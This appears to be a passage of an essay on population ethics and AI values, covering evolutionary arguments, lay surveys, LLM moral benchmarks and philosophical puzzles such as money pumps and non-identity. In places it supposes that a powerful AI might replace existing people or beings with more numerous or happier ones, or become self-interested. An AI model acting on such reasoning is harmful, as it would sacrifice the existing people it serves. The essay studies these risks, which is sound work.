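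The prediction's weakest assumption is that there will be enough selection, which requires many lineages to compete over a long period while their values keep changing. A powerful agent with stable goals would, like Gandhi refusing the pill, try to prevent those goals from changing in itself or its successors. If one such agent controlled everything, its values could last indefinitely even if they had nothing to do with reproduction. Hanson's argument is much stronger for a world of many rivals, where agents that ignore reproduction keep their values but become a shrinking share of the population.

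An agent of the kind Hanson describes would replace the ten beings in the earlier example with 10,000 of its own descendants if it could, even if those descendants would be miserable. So an agent can strongly prefer possible beings to existing ones without caring about anyone's good. On Hanson's argument, long selection supports at most a preference for one's own lineage, which is partial rather than impersonal.

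Selection may also limit how far ahead evolved creatures look. Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, calculated that the long-term real interest rate should be ln(2) per generation, or about 2% a year. At that rate, a benefit loses half its value with each generation of delay, so a benefit ten generations away is worth less than a thousandth of the same benefit today. A total utilitarian, by contrast, thinks well-being matters equally whenever it occurs. But Rogers was writing about people in a market economy, and Hanson's prediction concerns selection over a much longer period, which might produce different preferences.

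### Vallstrom's argument from diminishing returns

Daniel Vallstrom expects evolution to produce a much gentler result. In *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, Vallstrom (2026) argues that cooperation becomes more advantageous as societies become richer, and that this also applies to AI systems that meet the conditions for evolution.

He illustrates the idea with four equally capable hunter-gatherers, two cooperative and two not. By luck, one of each type brings home more food than they can use, and the others find nothing. The successful cooperator shares with the other cooperator, who survives, while the uncooperative hunter who found nothing starves. Later the luck reverses, and the cooperator who was helped returns the favour. The remaining uncooperative hunter finds nothing, gets no help and dies. Sharing works because extra food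 is worth little to someone who already has plenty. Real hunters often face this kind of luck. A study Vallstrom cites found that Hadza big-game hunters in Tanzania succeeded on average once every 37 hunting days in the wet season.

Under his strict definition of diminishing returns, the benefit must eventually grow more slowly than any root of the resources, such as the square root or cube root. A logarithm meets this condition. If life satisfaction depends on the logarithm of income, as several studies he cites have found, then going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much satisfaction as going from $100,000 to $200,000. A rich agent can therefore give a lot away without losing much. A preference of this shape also allows a consistent agent to keep a fixed budget for existing beings.

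The evidence that wealth makes people more cooperative is mixed. In ultimatum games, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. As the sum increases, people refuse unfair offers less often, which Vallstrom counts as cooperation. But he reports that proposers also tend to offer a smaller share of larger sums. In dictator games, where the other player can't refuse, people also give away a smaller share as the sum rises, and in some experiments people lie more readily for higher stakes. In another experiment he cites, wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. He also cites the decline in violence and prejudice over the past few centuries, when world income per person rose by about 1,400%. But education, law and much else changed during that time, so this trend is weak evidence about the effect of wealth.

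Appendix F of Vallstrom's paper describes his computer model, in which pairs of individuals first divide a sum that brings diminishing returns. The model then ranks everyone by cooperativeness and pairs the top individual with the top member of the lower half, the second with the second, and so on. The new pairs play another division game, in which offers settle at around half. If the person receiving the offer also adds to the proposer's gains, proposers eventually offer more than half to get good partners. With diminishing returns, individuals also offer more in the first game, because keeping the extra is worth little and generosity may help them later.

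This result supports the idea that partner choice can make agents fair. But a rule in the model matches cooperative individuals with each other, so the model can't show that such matching will occur. The model also includes no one too weak to be worth having as a partner.

### What an apparently empty sky shows

Vallstrom uses this reasoning to explain the Fermi paradox, the apparent conflict between the likely abundance of old civilisations and the lack of any sign of them. One civilisation could colonise the Milky Way in about 500,000 years, a short time by cosmic standards, if its probes started near the centre and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light. Vallstrom suggests that nobody has done this because old civilisations and very advanced AI systems are cooperative and would gain too little from the extra resources.

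He then argues that if old civilisations were utilitarian, they should have colonised the Earth or intervened here to relieve suffering and increase happiness. They appear not to have done so, and he concludes that they aren't utilitarian. Since they have presumably developed morally as well as technologically, he thinks utilitarianism is probably mistaken. He acknowledges that this argument assumes that old civilisations or advanced AI systems probably exist or have existed, and that their morals have evolved too. Elsewhere he suggests that an old civilisation would probably help another one that asked, if the request took few resources, but wouldn't try to intervene everywhere. He thinks we wouldn't blame it for failing to help the dinosaurs or the Neanderthals.

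The silence can't support the first premise. Suppose three possibilities are equally likely: there is no old civilisation near enough to matter, there is one that expands and intervenes, or there is one that keeps to itself. Seeing nothing rules out the second and leaves the other two at 50% each. This gives us no reason to think a quiet civilisation is more likely than none, and we can learn from a civilisation's morals only if it exists.

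His argument also counts against views other than utilitarianism. A civilisation with a person-affecting ethics that cared about all existing beings would have the same reason to relieve suffering on Earth, because the animals and people suffering here exist. So would one that was kind in Christiano's sense, if helping took a small enough part of its resources. If old civilisations do exist and have left us alone, that counts against the hope that evolution produces broad concern for the weak. Respect for autonomy might explain why they have not helped us, but it would not explain why they did not help dinosaurs, which had no plans for outsiders to respect.

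Diminishing returns also affect the two kinds of ethics differently. Suppose a being's welfare is the natural logarithm of its resources, so that one being with 100 units has a welfare of about 4.6. Dividing those units equally among ten beings gives a total welfare of about 23, and dividing them among about 37 beings gives the maximum total, almost 37. A person-affecting agent would soon run out of useful things to do for the first being. A total utilitarian would respond by creating more beings, and would want another galaxy as much as the last one. So if utilitarian civilisations are rare, diminishing returns can't be the reason.

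Hanson and Vallstrom start from the same process but make opposite predictions, largely because they disagree about expansion. Vallstrom points out that colonists need space, so their numbers can't grow exponentially for long, and that breeding very fast can be a disadvantage. He considers falling human birth rates consistent with this. But by his own estimate, slower growth would still fill the galaxy in 500,000 years. Even if most civilisations saw no point in expanding, a single exception would be visible everywhere. Hanson's reasoning about expansion therefore seems stronger, unless there are very few civilisations or they stop each other from expanding.

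### Whether AI training is a kind of evolution

Vallstrom's prediction applies to AI systems only if they evolve, which requires that they vary, pass their differences on to copies, and leave more or fewer copies because of those differences. Ordinary training instead repeatedly adjusts one network to score better, and that network doesn't compete with others to leave copies. Direct reciprocity also has no role unless developers train systems together in repeated games, because otherwise a network gains nothing by returning another network's favours.

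Something more like selection happens between finished models, as developers build on the ones customers like and abandon others. But this resembles breeding more than natural selection, because the developers decide what counts as success. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* similarly argues that developers can train an AI to care about human well-being instead of its own, whereas evolution can't stably produce an organism that lives only for the good of an unrelated species. Even domestication doesn't go that far. If people instead bred AI systems that had to survive by themselves in the physical world, the essay predicts that those systems would become self-interested and might replace us.

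Training can still pass on some results of human evolution, because language models learn from human writing. The essay notes that they may imitate our survival instinct, and Vallstrom expects them to imitate our cooperation. He cites little evidence, and it is mixed. In one 2024 comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated most, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated only weakly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed to cooperate. All three had learned from large amounts of human writing, so that training evidently didn't make them equally cooperative.

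AI systems might undergo something closer to real evolution if they could copy and modify themselves and compete for computing power. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* predicts that such systems would be self-interested, while Vallstrom expects them to cooperate. Both could be right, because self-interested agents often cooperate with useful partners. The outcome for existing people would depend on whether they were among those partners.

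### From equals to the powerless

The condition for direct reciprocity assumed that both sides can give the same benefit. If a strong agent helps a weak one at a cost of c each time, and the most the weak one can give back is β, the strong agent gains by cooperating only when

w > c/β.

The probability w that they will meet again can't be more than 1, so if β is no larger than c, the strong agent has no incentive to help, however likely the two are to meet again. Hamilton's rule gives no reason to help unrelated beings either, because their relatedness r is zero. Vallstrom's model leads to fair offers among individuals who may need each other, so it gives no reason to expect fairness towards beings whom nobody needs.

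If sparing humans takes only a billionth of a much stronger AI's resources, as Christiano and Greenblatt suggest, even a very small return might make it worthwhile. But this would be trade rather than concern, and it would end if the AI found another way to get what humans had offered, using fewer resources.

Reputation could protect even beings that have nothing to offer, if powerful agents took another agent's treatment of the weak as a sign of how it would treat them. Vallstrom suggests something like this when he says that vegetarians may signal considerateness by their diet. Human experience isn't very reassuring, since people who keep animals in harsh conditions don't generally seem to lose the trust of those they do business with.

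## What people and present AI systems prefer

Broome thinks our most common intuition is that adding people to the world is ethically neutral. Psychologists had published almost nothing on whether ordinary people share this intuition until *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reported nine experiments with American participants.

### Whether a happy newcomer improves the world

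In one of these experiments, 157 people imagined a world of one million people whose lives are all exactly neutral, at 0 on a scale from −100 (the worst imaginable suffering) to +100 (the best imaginable bliss). Participants rated how the world would change if one more person lived in it, at +100, −100 or 0. The ratings ran from 1 ("much worse") to 7 ("much better"), so anyone who agrees with Narveson should choose 4 for the added happy person. Caviola and colleagues then put similar questions to another 369 people, who imagined either an empty world or one with 10 billion people whose lives are neutral.

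| World before the addition | Happy newcomer | Neutral newcomer | Unhappy newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| One million neutral people | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

On average, participants thought the happy newcomer improved the world in all three cases. They also thought adding a miserable person was about as bad as adding a happy one was good, which conflicts with the procreation asymmetry. The empty world is the hardest case to explain on a person-affecting view. Participants rated the happy newcomer's addition highest there, and they can't have been thinking of her effects on others because there was nobody else to affect.

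These averages don't show how many people are neutral. If half the participants chose 4 and half chose 6, the average would be 5. The added person was also as happy as anyone can be, in worlds that otherwise contained no happiness. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. The average answer was 4.45, much closer to the midpoint.

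The economist Dean Spears had found a similar division of opinion in a study that Caviola and colleagues summarise. He asked people to rank six populations, of either 10 billion people or "many more", with bad, good or excellent lives. The larger population was thought better by 46% of participants when lives were excellent, but by only 35% when lives were good. When lives were bad, 69% preferred the smaller population. In *Making people happy or making happy people?* (2017), Spears concluded that many but not all participants could prefer a larger population with good lives if average well-being fell only a little or not at all. Some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, so their answers may partly reflect worries about the people already there.

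In a later study, Spears described a couple who were considering another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought it was morally relevant to the decision if the child's life would be full of suffering, and equally if it would be full of happiness. Only 15% took the strict asymmetric view that the suffering mattered and the happiness didn't. These answers don't necessarily contradict Broome's judgement about his own couple, because he asks a different question, whether a couple do wrong by remaining childless. Someone can answer no and still think that a happy child would make the world better, if creating the child is good but optional. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may see it this way, but they didn't test it.

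People seem to apply a stricter standard to creating a population than to judging one. In another of the nine experiments, one group of participants imagined a world in which some people feel as if they are falling in love and the rest feel as if someone is torturing them. They thought about 75% would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all, or three happy people for each unhappy one. A different group, asked about happiness and suffering that were mild and equally intense, required about 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. But in preliminary studies, people wanted a higher ratio before they would push a button to create such a world. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* puts that ratio at roughly 100 to 1. The center campaigns on this issue, and Caviola and colleagues warn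 that wording may explain part of the difference. Even so, the answers about the button are probably a better guide to what people would do if they could create others.

### Population size and average happiness

People can think it good to add a happy person to the world without being total utilitarians, who would always prefer the larger of two equally happy civilisations. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 participants to choose between two civilisations that differed only in size, with plenty of planets and no overpopulation. Those who compared happy civilisations answered on a scale where 7 was a strong preference for the larger. Their average was 5.12 for 1,000 versus 10,000 inhabitants and 4.33 for one million versus ten million. For one billion versus ten billion it was 3.71, a slight preference for the smaller. The median participant thought the ideal happy civilisation would have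 1.5 million people.

Participants also cared a great deal about average happiness. In another experiment with 461 participants, the 213 who judged happy civilisations compared one of 1,000 people at +100 with larger ones at lower levels. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 to the smaller group, were about evenly balanced when the 100,000 were at +70, and preferred the smaller group when the 100,000 were at +50. They preferred the smaller group even to a billion people at +50, who have 500,000 times as much total happiness.

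In the example of the ten beings, the 10,000 new beings have 400 times as much welfare in total as the ten, but less than half as much each. These results suggest that people would prefer the world with the ten, although they might worry that such a small group would die out. People could have this preference without being concerned for the ten as existing beings, because someone who cared only about average welfare would share it.

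Some participants contradicted themselves because they cared about averages. In an experiment with 482 people, some compared a world of 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100 with a world that had the same people plus another 1,000 at −90. They tended to prefer the second world, whose only advantage is a higher average. But when asked in general whether it is good or bad for such unhappy people to come into existence, they tended to say it is bad. Of those who considered unhappy worlds, 35% favoured totals in the general question and averages in the specific one.

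The researchers had asked half of these participants, and half of the 461, to follow their first reaction, and the rest to "think long and hard". Those told to think hard favoured totals somewhat more. When the choice was between 1,000 people at +100 and 100,000 at +70, their mean answer was 4.21, compared with 3.51 for the others, on a scale where 7 is a strong preference for the greater total. Caviola and colleagues point out that comparing averages took less arithmetic in most of these questions, so people in a hurry may just have picked the easier comparison. Averages and totals are both impersonal measures, so a person can switch from one to the other without caring any more or less about existing people in particular.

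Participants in the nine experiments compared civilisations of which only one would come into existence, or judged a world with and without an additional person whose arrival harmed nobody. They never had to weigh existing people against possible ones, for example by deciding whether 1,000 living people should die so that 2,000 happier ones could live.

### Extinction and the deaths it involves

A thought experiment by Parfit comes closer to testing this. Schubert and colleagues adapted it by describing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most participants ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater than the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying. A presentist should say yes, because going from no catastrophe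 to 80% dying kills four times as many existing people as going from 80% to everyone. Many impersonal views imply that the second difference is greater, because survivors could rebuild and have an enormous number of descendants, and extinction would prevent all of those lives.

Schubert and colleagues asked 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. Some participants got a version of the question in which the catastrophe killed zebras, made people sterile instead of killing them, or put at risk a very long and very happy future. Others got a reminder about long-term consequences. The table shows the percentage who thought extinction was uniquely bad, meaning that the step from 80% to everyone was the greater of the two.

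| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The answers to the standard version look person-affecting. Suppose that people now alive have a total welfare of W ahead of them, that later generations would have F, and that an agent counts existing people's welfare w times as much as later people's. If humanity recovers fully after losing 80% of its members, that catastrophe amounts to a loss of 0.8wW. Going from there to extinction means a further loss of 0.2wW + F. The agent therefore finds extinction uniquely bad when

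F > 0.6wW.

If F is a hundred times W, an agent that doesn't find extinction uniquely bad must have a w of at least about 167. Most people may not give existing lives that much extra weight, though. A one-paragraph reminder that survivors could go on to a long future raised the British figure from 23% to 50%, so many participants probably hadn't thought about later generations before reading it.

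The version with the happy future is a better test, because participants knew what extinction would prevent. Still, about a quarter of the British group and a third of the American group thought the deaths of the first 80% made the greater difference. These participants are the most likely to hold a person-affecting view, though some may have doubted that such a future would happen.

However, the people who found extinction uniquely bad may not have been counting possible people's happiness. Over a third of the American zebra group thought zebra extinction uniquely bad, and they seem unlikely to have been adding up the happiness of future zebras. They may value the species itself. People who read the description of the happy future also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture.

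Concern for the victims explains some of the results too. In Britain, twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad when it resulted from sterilisation, which kills nobody. The increase among Americans was smaller and may have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who scored higher on a test of resisting a tempting wrong answer were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Existing beliefs about the subject mattered far more. Among people who considered reducing the risk of extinction and similar disasters the most important cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad in the standard version.

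A more recent paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), has similar gaps. In its three surveys, two American and one Chinese, 66% to 70% of participants thought that human extinction within a century would be bad, and 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad. In one of the American surveys, participants' strongest reasons for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. Only the duty to future generations is clearly about people yet to come, and someone can accept it without thinking there should be as many of them as possible.

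Another American group ranked preventing extinction below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. This is weak evidence that people put existing people first, because the median American thought there was a 5% chance of extinction this century. If extinction meant everyone dying at once, that chance would mean about 400 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, so a presentist who believed the estimate would have good reason to rank extinction higher. Participants probably weren't reasoning this way. In an experiment with 1,000 people, Coleman and colleagues got participants to lower the probability at which they thought extinction should become society's top priority from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but this didn't change how they would divide money between extinction and other problems. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't rigorously examine how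 people feel about those who exist now.

People's views therefore seem to be mixed. Most of the evidence counts against strict neutrality, since people tend to think that adding happy people makes the world better. But they care less about additional people as numbers grow, and when they consider a catastrophe, they think first of those it kills. Neither tendency fits total utilitarianism. The evidence as a whole would fit an agent that gives possible people some value but seldom thinks about them.

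### Identified and statistical victims

People are also said to give more to one named victim than to many anonymous ones. Psychologists call this the identifiable-victim effect, and it might look like evidence that humans care about particular individuals rather than the amount of good in the world.

Identifying a victim has, at best, a small effect on how much help people offer. *The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of 0.05 between the two, so identification accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in help. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims, or in studies with features such as a photograph of a child in poverty and a request for money.

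Later attempts to repeat two well-known experiments have failed to reproduce their results. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a 2007 study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic on donations to identifiable and statistical victims. Maier and colleagues repeated that study in 2024 and found no support for the idea that people give more to identifiable victims. They estimated the size of the effect at zero, with an upper bound of 0.3% of the variation in donations. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a 2005 experiment in which Kogut and Ritov had found that people favoured identified victims only when there was a single victim. They tested 2,003 American participants and found no evidence for this pattern.

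Even a large effect would not show that people favour existing beings over possible ones. Suppose one of the 1,000 children in a village will die next month without a vaccine, and nobody knows which one. That child is a statistical victim, but she already exists, so a presentist counts her as much as a child whose photograph appears on a poster. Conversely, a couple may choose a name and furnish a room for a daughter they haven't yet conceived. She is vivid to them but still only a possible being. Someone who helps the child on the poster and ignores the village favours one existing person over others, which departs from both presentism and utilitarianism.

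The effect could matter indirectly, because if people needed a face or a name before they cared about anyone, they would care very little about most possible beings. But the failed replications weaken this explanation, and the survey participants rated happy new people highly while knowing only how happy they would be.

### Moral tests of AI models

No one appears to have published a test of whether AI models would say that adding a happy person improves the world, or whether they would replace existing people with happier ones. The closest tests mostly concern harming or helping people who already exist.

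One of these, *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), tested a range of language models on statements from the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale and a larger set based on them. The scale measures two parts of utilitarian thinking separately. Impartial beneficence is the wish to maximise overall welfare, whoever receives it, and instrumental harm is the willingness to harm some people to increase overall welfare. Most models strongly endorsed impartial beneficence and strongly rejected instrumental harm, a combination that matched neither the lay sample nor any particular moral theory.

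Barnett's guess that GPT-4 was already more utilitarian than the average human therefore seems half right for models of this kind, since they tend to be more impartial than people but more reluctant to cause harm. Smaller models endorsed impartial beneficence to an extreme degree, while larger ones were closer to the lay sample. This is the opposite of what one might expect if intelligence led to impartial ethics, but it is weak evidence about how greater intelligence affects a mind's values, because larger models may be better at imitating the people who wrote their training data.

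A model that acted on these answers would help strangers and would refuse to kill the ten beings to make room for the 10,000. Its ethics could still be either person-affecting or impersonal, because the refusal could come from a side constraint, and a high score for impartial beneficence is compatible with Narveson's neutrality.

Trolley problems give similar results. In the standard case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it towards one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that seven models would pull the lever and one declined to choose. Only Google's Gemini would push the man, while six models refused and one declined to choose. OpenAI's GPT-5 objected to pushing him as direct, intentional killing, and Claude objected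 that it uses a person as an instrument. Both objections would also count against replacement, which kills existing beings to free their resources.

Models differ considerably, though. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) tested six models on 32 dilemmas about causing harm in person, ten times each. Alibaba's QwQ was the most willing to endorse the utilitarian act, followed by Google's Gemma 3, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was the least willing. The paper also found that models are more utilitarian in groups. If this holds generally, tests of single models could be misleading about systems made of many cooperating copies.

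*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examined which lives models would rather save. On a list of humans and animals, the small model Qwen3.5 9B ranked saving 60 humans highest, with a score of 2.91. Saving two humans came next at 2.27, ahead of 60 orca whales at 1.95, and saving one cockroach came last at −2.16. When the choice was between people of different nationalities, the outcomes it ranked highest each involved 60 people and those it ranked lowest each involved one, so the number of lives seems to have mattered a good deal. This shows a preference for humans and for saving more of them, but again only among beings who exist, because the model never had to compare saving two humans with creating 60.

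Developers' statements about the values they want their models to have could fill part of this gap. Adelstein quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude will follow the true ethics if there is one, but this doesn't specify whether that ethics is person-affecting or impersonal. A model that fulfilled this hope would treat existing people according to whichever view it came to believe, so the hope alone doesn't guarantee them any particular treatment.

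### What a model's answers can show

A model's moral answers depend heavily on how it is prompted. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested models on trolley dilemmas under ten different ethical instructions. The models agreed to intervene 82% of the time on average after a single sentence in favour of utilitarianism, but less than 45% of the time when the instruction emphasised family or law.

*Silent Arbitration* (2026) had models adopt eight pairs of opposing characters and measured the models' stances on a scale from −2 to +2. One character was a committed act utilitarian, who believes that no act is forbidden in itself and that sacrificing one person to save several can be right. The average gap between the two characters in a pair ranged from 2.58 to 3.76 points, out of a possible 4. A short description was enough to move a model most of the way across the scale. This makes it hard to say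 which ethics such a model has, because it can play a presentist or a total utilitarian on request, and an average over its usual answers mostly describes the character its developers have trained it to play by default.

The reasons that models give are not fully reliable either. *Pull or Not to Pull?* compared each answer with its explanation. When the instruction was based on moral rules, 14% of answers conflicted with their explanations. The rules often included never harming innocent people, but models sometimes chose by consequences anyway when the stakes were high. This is a reason for concern about the ten beings, because a system able to replace a population would face very high stakes.

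People also contradict themselves in surveys, as the participants who preferred extra miserable people did, so inconsistency alone doesn't show that a model has no values. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a systematic way to look for contradictions. In one example, the researchers asked a small Llama model about dividing money between rural and busy city libraries, first stressing the benefit to rural communities and then the loss of library use in the busy branches. They turned its answers into logical statements and checked them for conflicts. A similar test could ask a model whether adding a happy person is an improvement, whether adding enough happy people can be worth a loss to existing people, and whether it accepts what follows from its two answers.

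Even consistent answers may not predict behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a gap between the preferences models report and what they do. Yudkowsky and Soares's imagined maker of titanium cubes illustrates how an agent could give good answers without having good motives. Answers may still be useful evidence, because in a language model the same network produces both the answers and the actions, and training that changes one will often change the other.

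A more powerful system would also differ from the models in these tests. Developers would have trained it further, perhaps on long tasks where kindness makes success harder. It would face options that a chatbot never has, so a rule learned from trolley problems might not extend to them. It would also give up resources it could use if it spared people's land or sunlight, whereas a model loses nothing by choosing to save people in a questionnaire.

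A better test would give a model control of a simulated economy on which existing characters depend, and let it keep them, replace them or share with them. Researchers could then make the possible gains from replacement a thousand times larger and see how its choices change. If the model still gave existing characters the same fraction of its resources, it would be acting as if it had a budget for them. If it spared them only when the gains from replacement were small, it would be acting as if it merely gave their welfare extra weight. A model that recognised the simulation might behave differently outside it, but its choices would at least concern existing and possible beings, unlike its answers to trolley problems.

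## Whether concern for existing beings survives consistency and reflection

Contradictory views about population can do harm when an agent that can create beings holds them, because it acts on its views, whereas nobody acts on survey participants' answers. Philosophers have found several situations in which a person-affecting view seems to lead such an agent to make bad choices. If the view can't be revised to avoid these choices, an agent that values consistency might abandon its special concern for existing beings. It might also lose that concern after thinking long enough about what "existing" means.

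### Creating Ann at 5 or at 10

Suppose an agent can create Ann with a lifetime welfare of 5, create her with a welfare of 10, or not create her, and the choice affects nobody else. Someone who is neutral about adding happy people might think that creating her at 5 and creating her at 10 are each exactly as good as not creating her. Then creating her at 5 would be exactly as good as creating her at 10. But she exists in both cases, and 10 is better for her, so at least one of the neutral judgements is false.

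In *Should We Value Population?* (2005), Broome uses an argument of this form to show that at most one level of welfare can be neutral in this sense. Adding someone above that level makes the world better, and adding someone below it makes the world worse. He allows that the level may depend on how many other people there are and how well off they are. Under total utilitarianism the level is zero, and under a critical-level view it is usually higher.

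An agent that is neutral about creating Ann at welfare level 10, and also neutral about creating her at level 5, can end up halving her welfare for two cents. Suppose it has a machine that will create Ann at level 10 tomorrow. A trader offers one of the agent's existing friends a cent if the agent cancels, and it agrees because it is neutral about whether Ann exists. The trader then offers another cent if the agent sets the machine to create Ann at level 5, and it agrees for the same reason. If the trader had offered two cents for changing the setting directly from 10 to 5, the agent would have refused, because Ann would have existed either way and been worse off at 5.

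Shah (2022), *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*, uses the same intuitions to build a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they leave it poorer. Once the only settings left are 5 and 10, the agent would pay perhaps a dollar to raise Ann to 10. The agent is then back where it started but 98 cents poorer, and the trader can begin again. Shah directs the argument at ordinary intuitions and acknowledges that it does not apply to many person-affecting views in the literature.

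An agent that looks ahead can escape it too. It would foresee paying the dollar, refuse the second cent, and never create Ann. But looking ahead doesn't protect Ann if the trades stop after two cents, because those trades make nobody who already exists worse off.

A little algebra shows what consistency requires here. Let v be the weight that the agent gives to Ann's welfare when her existence depends on its choice, and s the weight it gives when she will exist either way. Creating her at 5 is worth 5v, raising her from 5 to 10 is worth 5s, and cancelling her creation at 10 loses 10v. Going round the whole circle therefore seems to gain the agent

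5v + 5s − 10v = 5(s − v),

although it ends where it began. If s is 1 and v is 0, the apparent gain is 5, and a trader could charge the agent almost that much each time. If v is 0.1, the gain is still 4.5, so giving possible beings a little weight doesn't solve the problem. It disappears only if s equals v. A total utilitarian sets both at 1, but an agent could also set both at 0 and never care about Ann, even after she exists.

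### Circles that almost everyone prefers

In the trades with Ann, only one person's welfare is at stake. One might hope that the trouble goes away if an agent ranks one outcome above another only when nearly everyone would be better off. Sakamoto (2025), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, proves that it doesn't. The proof, applied to three people, gives these six outcomes, where a dash means that the person never exists:

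| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | – |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | – | 4 | 2 |

Outcome 1 is better than outcome 2 for Ann and Ben, and Cal can't object because he doesn't exist in outcome 2. Each outcome is likewise better than the next for two of the three people, while the third exists in only one of the two outcomes. But outcome 6 is better than outcome 1 for Ben and Cal, so the ranking is circular. The same happens with any larger number of people, even if all but one of them agree at every step.

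Sakamoto also extends Broome's chain to a whole population. The chain starts with everyone at the same welfare, leaves one person out, then puts that person back with slightly higher welfare, and repeats this for everyone. If leaving someone out and putting them back are both neutral, the last outcome is exactly as good as the first, even though everyone is better off in the last.

A view that ranks outcomes by who benefits can break the circle only by letting one person's non-existence block a comparison, even when everyone else would rank the two outcomes the same way. A total utilitarian avoids this problem by ranking outcomes by their totals, which alternate between 9 and 6 in the table.

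### The non-identity problem

Parfit's best-known version of the non-identity problem concerns a community that must choose between depleting its resources and conserving them. Depletion makes life slightly better for a couple of centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But such a large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually nobody alive under depletion would have existed under conservation. If the later people's lives are still worth living, depletion has made nobody worse off, but it still seems wrong.

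According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, philosophers widely recognised the problem by the 1980s, and many thought the obvious solution was to reject the person-affecting intuition. However, Thornley notes in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that a growing number of philosophers think it is permissible to create a person with a barely good life instead of a different person with a wonderful one. An agent that makes minds to order would face this choice whenever it changed a design, because a new design would usually produce a different individual.

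Thornley calls views that permit the worse choice narrow, and views that forbid it wide. He argues that both kinds fail. Suppose an agent can create Amy at 1, create Bobby at 100, or create both at 10. A narrow view permits Amy at 1 when Bobby at 100 is the only alternative. Once creating both becomes possible, there are three things the view could imply, and Thornley finds each of them implausible:

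- The agent may still create only Amy at 1, although creating both would be better for her and would give Bobby a good life.
- The agent may create both, which lowers Bobby from 100 to 10 for the sake of giving Amy a mediocre life. Even total utilitarianism forbids this, since 20 is less than 100.
- The agent may create only Bobby. Adding an option that is itself wrong has then made it wrong to create Amy at 1, which was permissible before.

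He compares the last of these to an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie rather than blueberry. When the waiter said there was also cherry, Morgenbesser switched to blueberry.

Thornley argues against wide views with a case involving two levers. Pulling the left lever creates Amy with a welfare of 1, and pulling the right lever prevents the creation of Bobby, who would have a welfare of 100. A wide view permits each pull by itself, since creating a happy person is optional. But if the levers are tied together, pulling them means creating Amy instead of Bobby, which a wide view forbids. A defender could reply that an agent who has pulled the left lever may no longer pull the right one. But then whether a couple may have a happy child could depend on whether they turned down the chance to have a happier one decades ago.

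Thornley concludes that, other things being equal, we are required to create people who would have good lives. In *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry*, Adelstein similarly argues that because we have a reason to take certain sequences of actions whose only effect is to create a happy person, we also have some reason to create one in a single step.

Thornley's argument is strong if the aim is to find the correct ethics, but it has less force for an agent that already has person-affecting motives. Such an agent can treat tied and untied levers differently without losing anything it cares about, so it may have no reason of its own to change those motives.

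### Caring about beings only once they exist

Before Ann exists, a presentist isn't vulnerable to the trades involving her, because it doesn't care whether she will have 5 or 10. The difficulty arises once she exists and it has to start caring. An online discussion of a robot that serves only the people alive when it acts gave a simple example, in which Alice is alive throughout and Bob is born between two choices. The numbers show how much each option adds to their welfare.

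| When | Option | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Bob is born | Favour Alice | 1 | −1 |
| Before Bob is born | Favour Bob | 0 | 2 |
| After Bob is born | Favour Alice | 2 | −2 |
| After Bob is born | Favour Bob | 0 | 1 |

At the first choice only Alice counts, so a presentist favours her. At the second both count, so it favours Bob, which adds 1 in total, while favouring Alice would add nothing. Alice ends with 1 and Bob with 0. If the agent had favoured Bob first and Alice second, Alice would have had 2 and Bob would still have had 0. Each choice is sensible by the presentist's own standard, yet the result is worse for Alice and no better for Bob.

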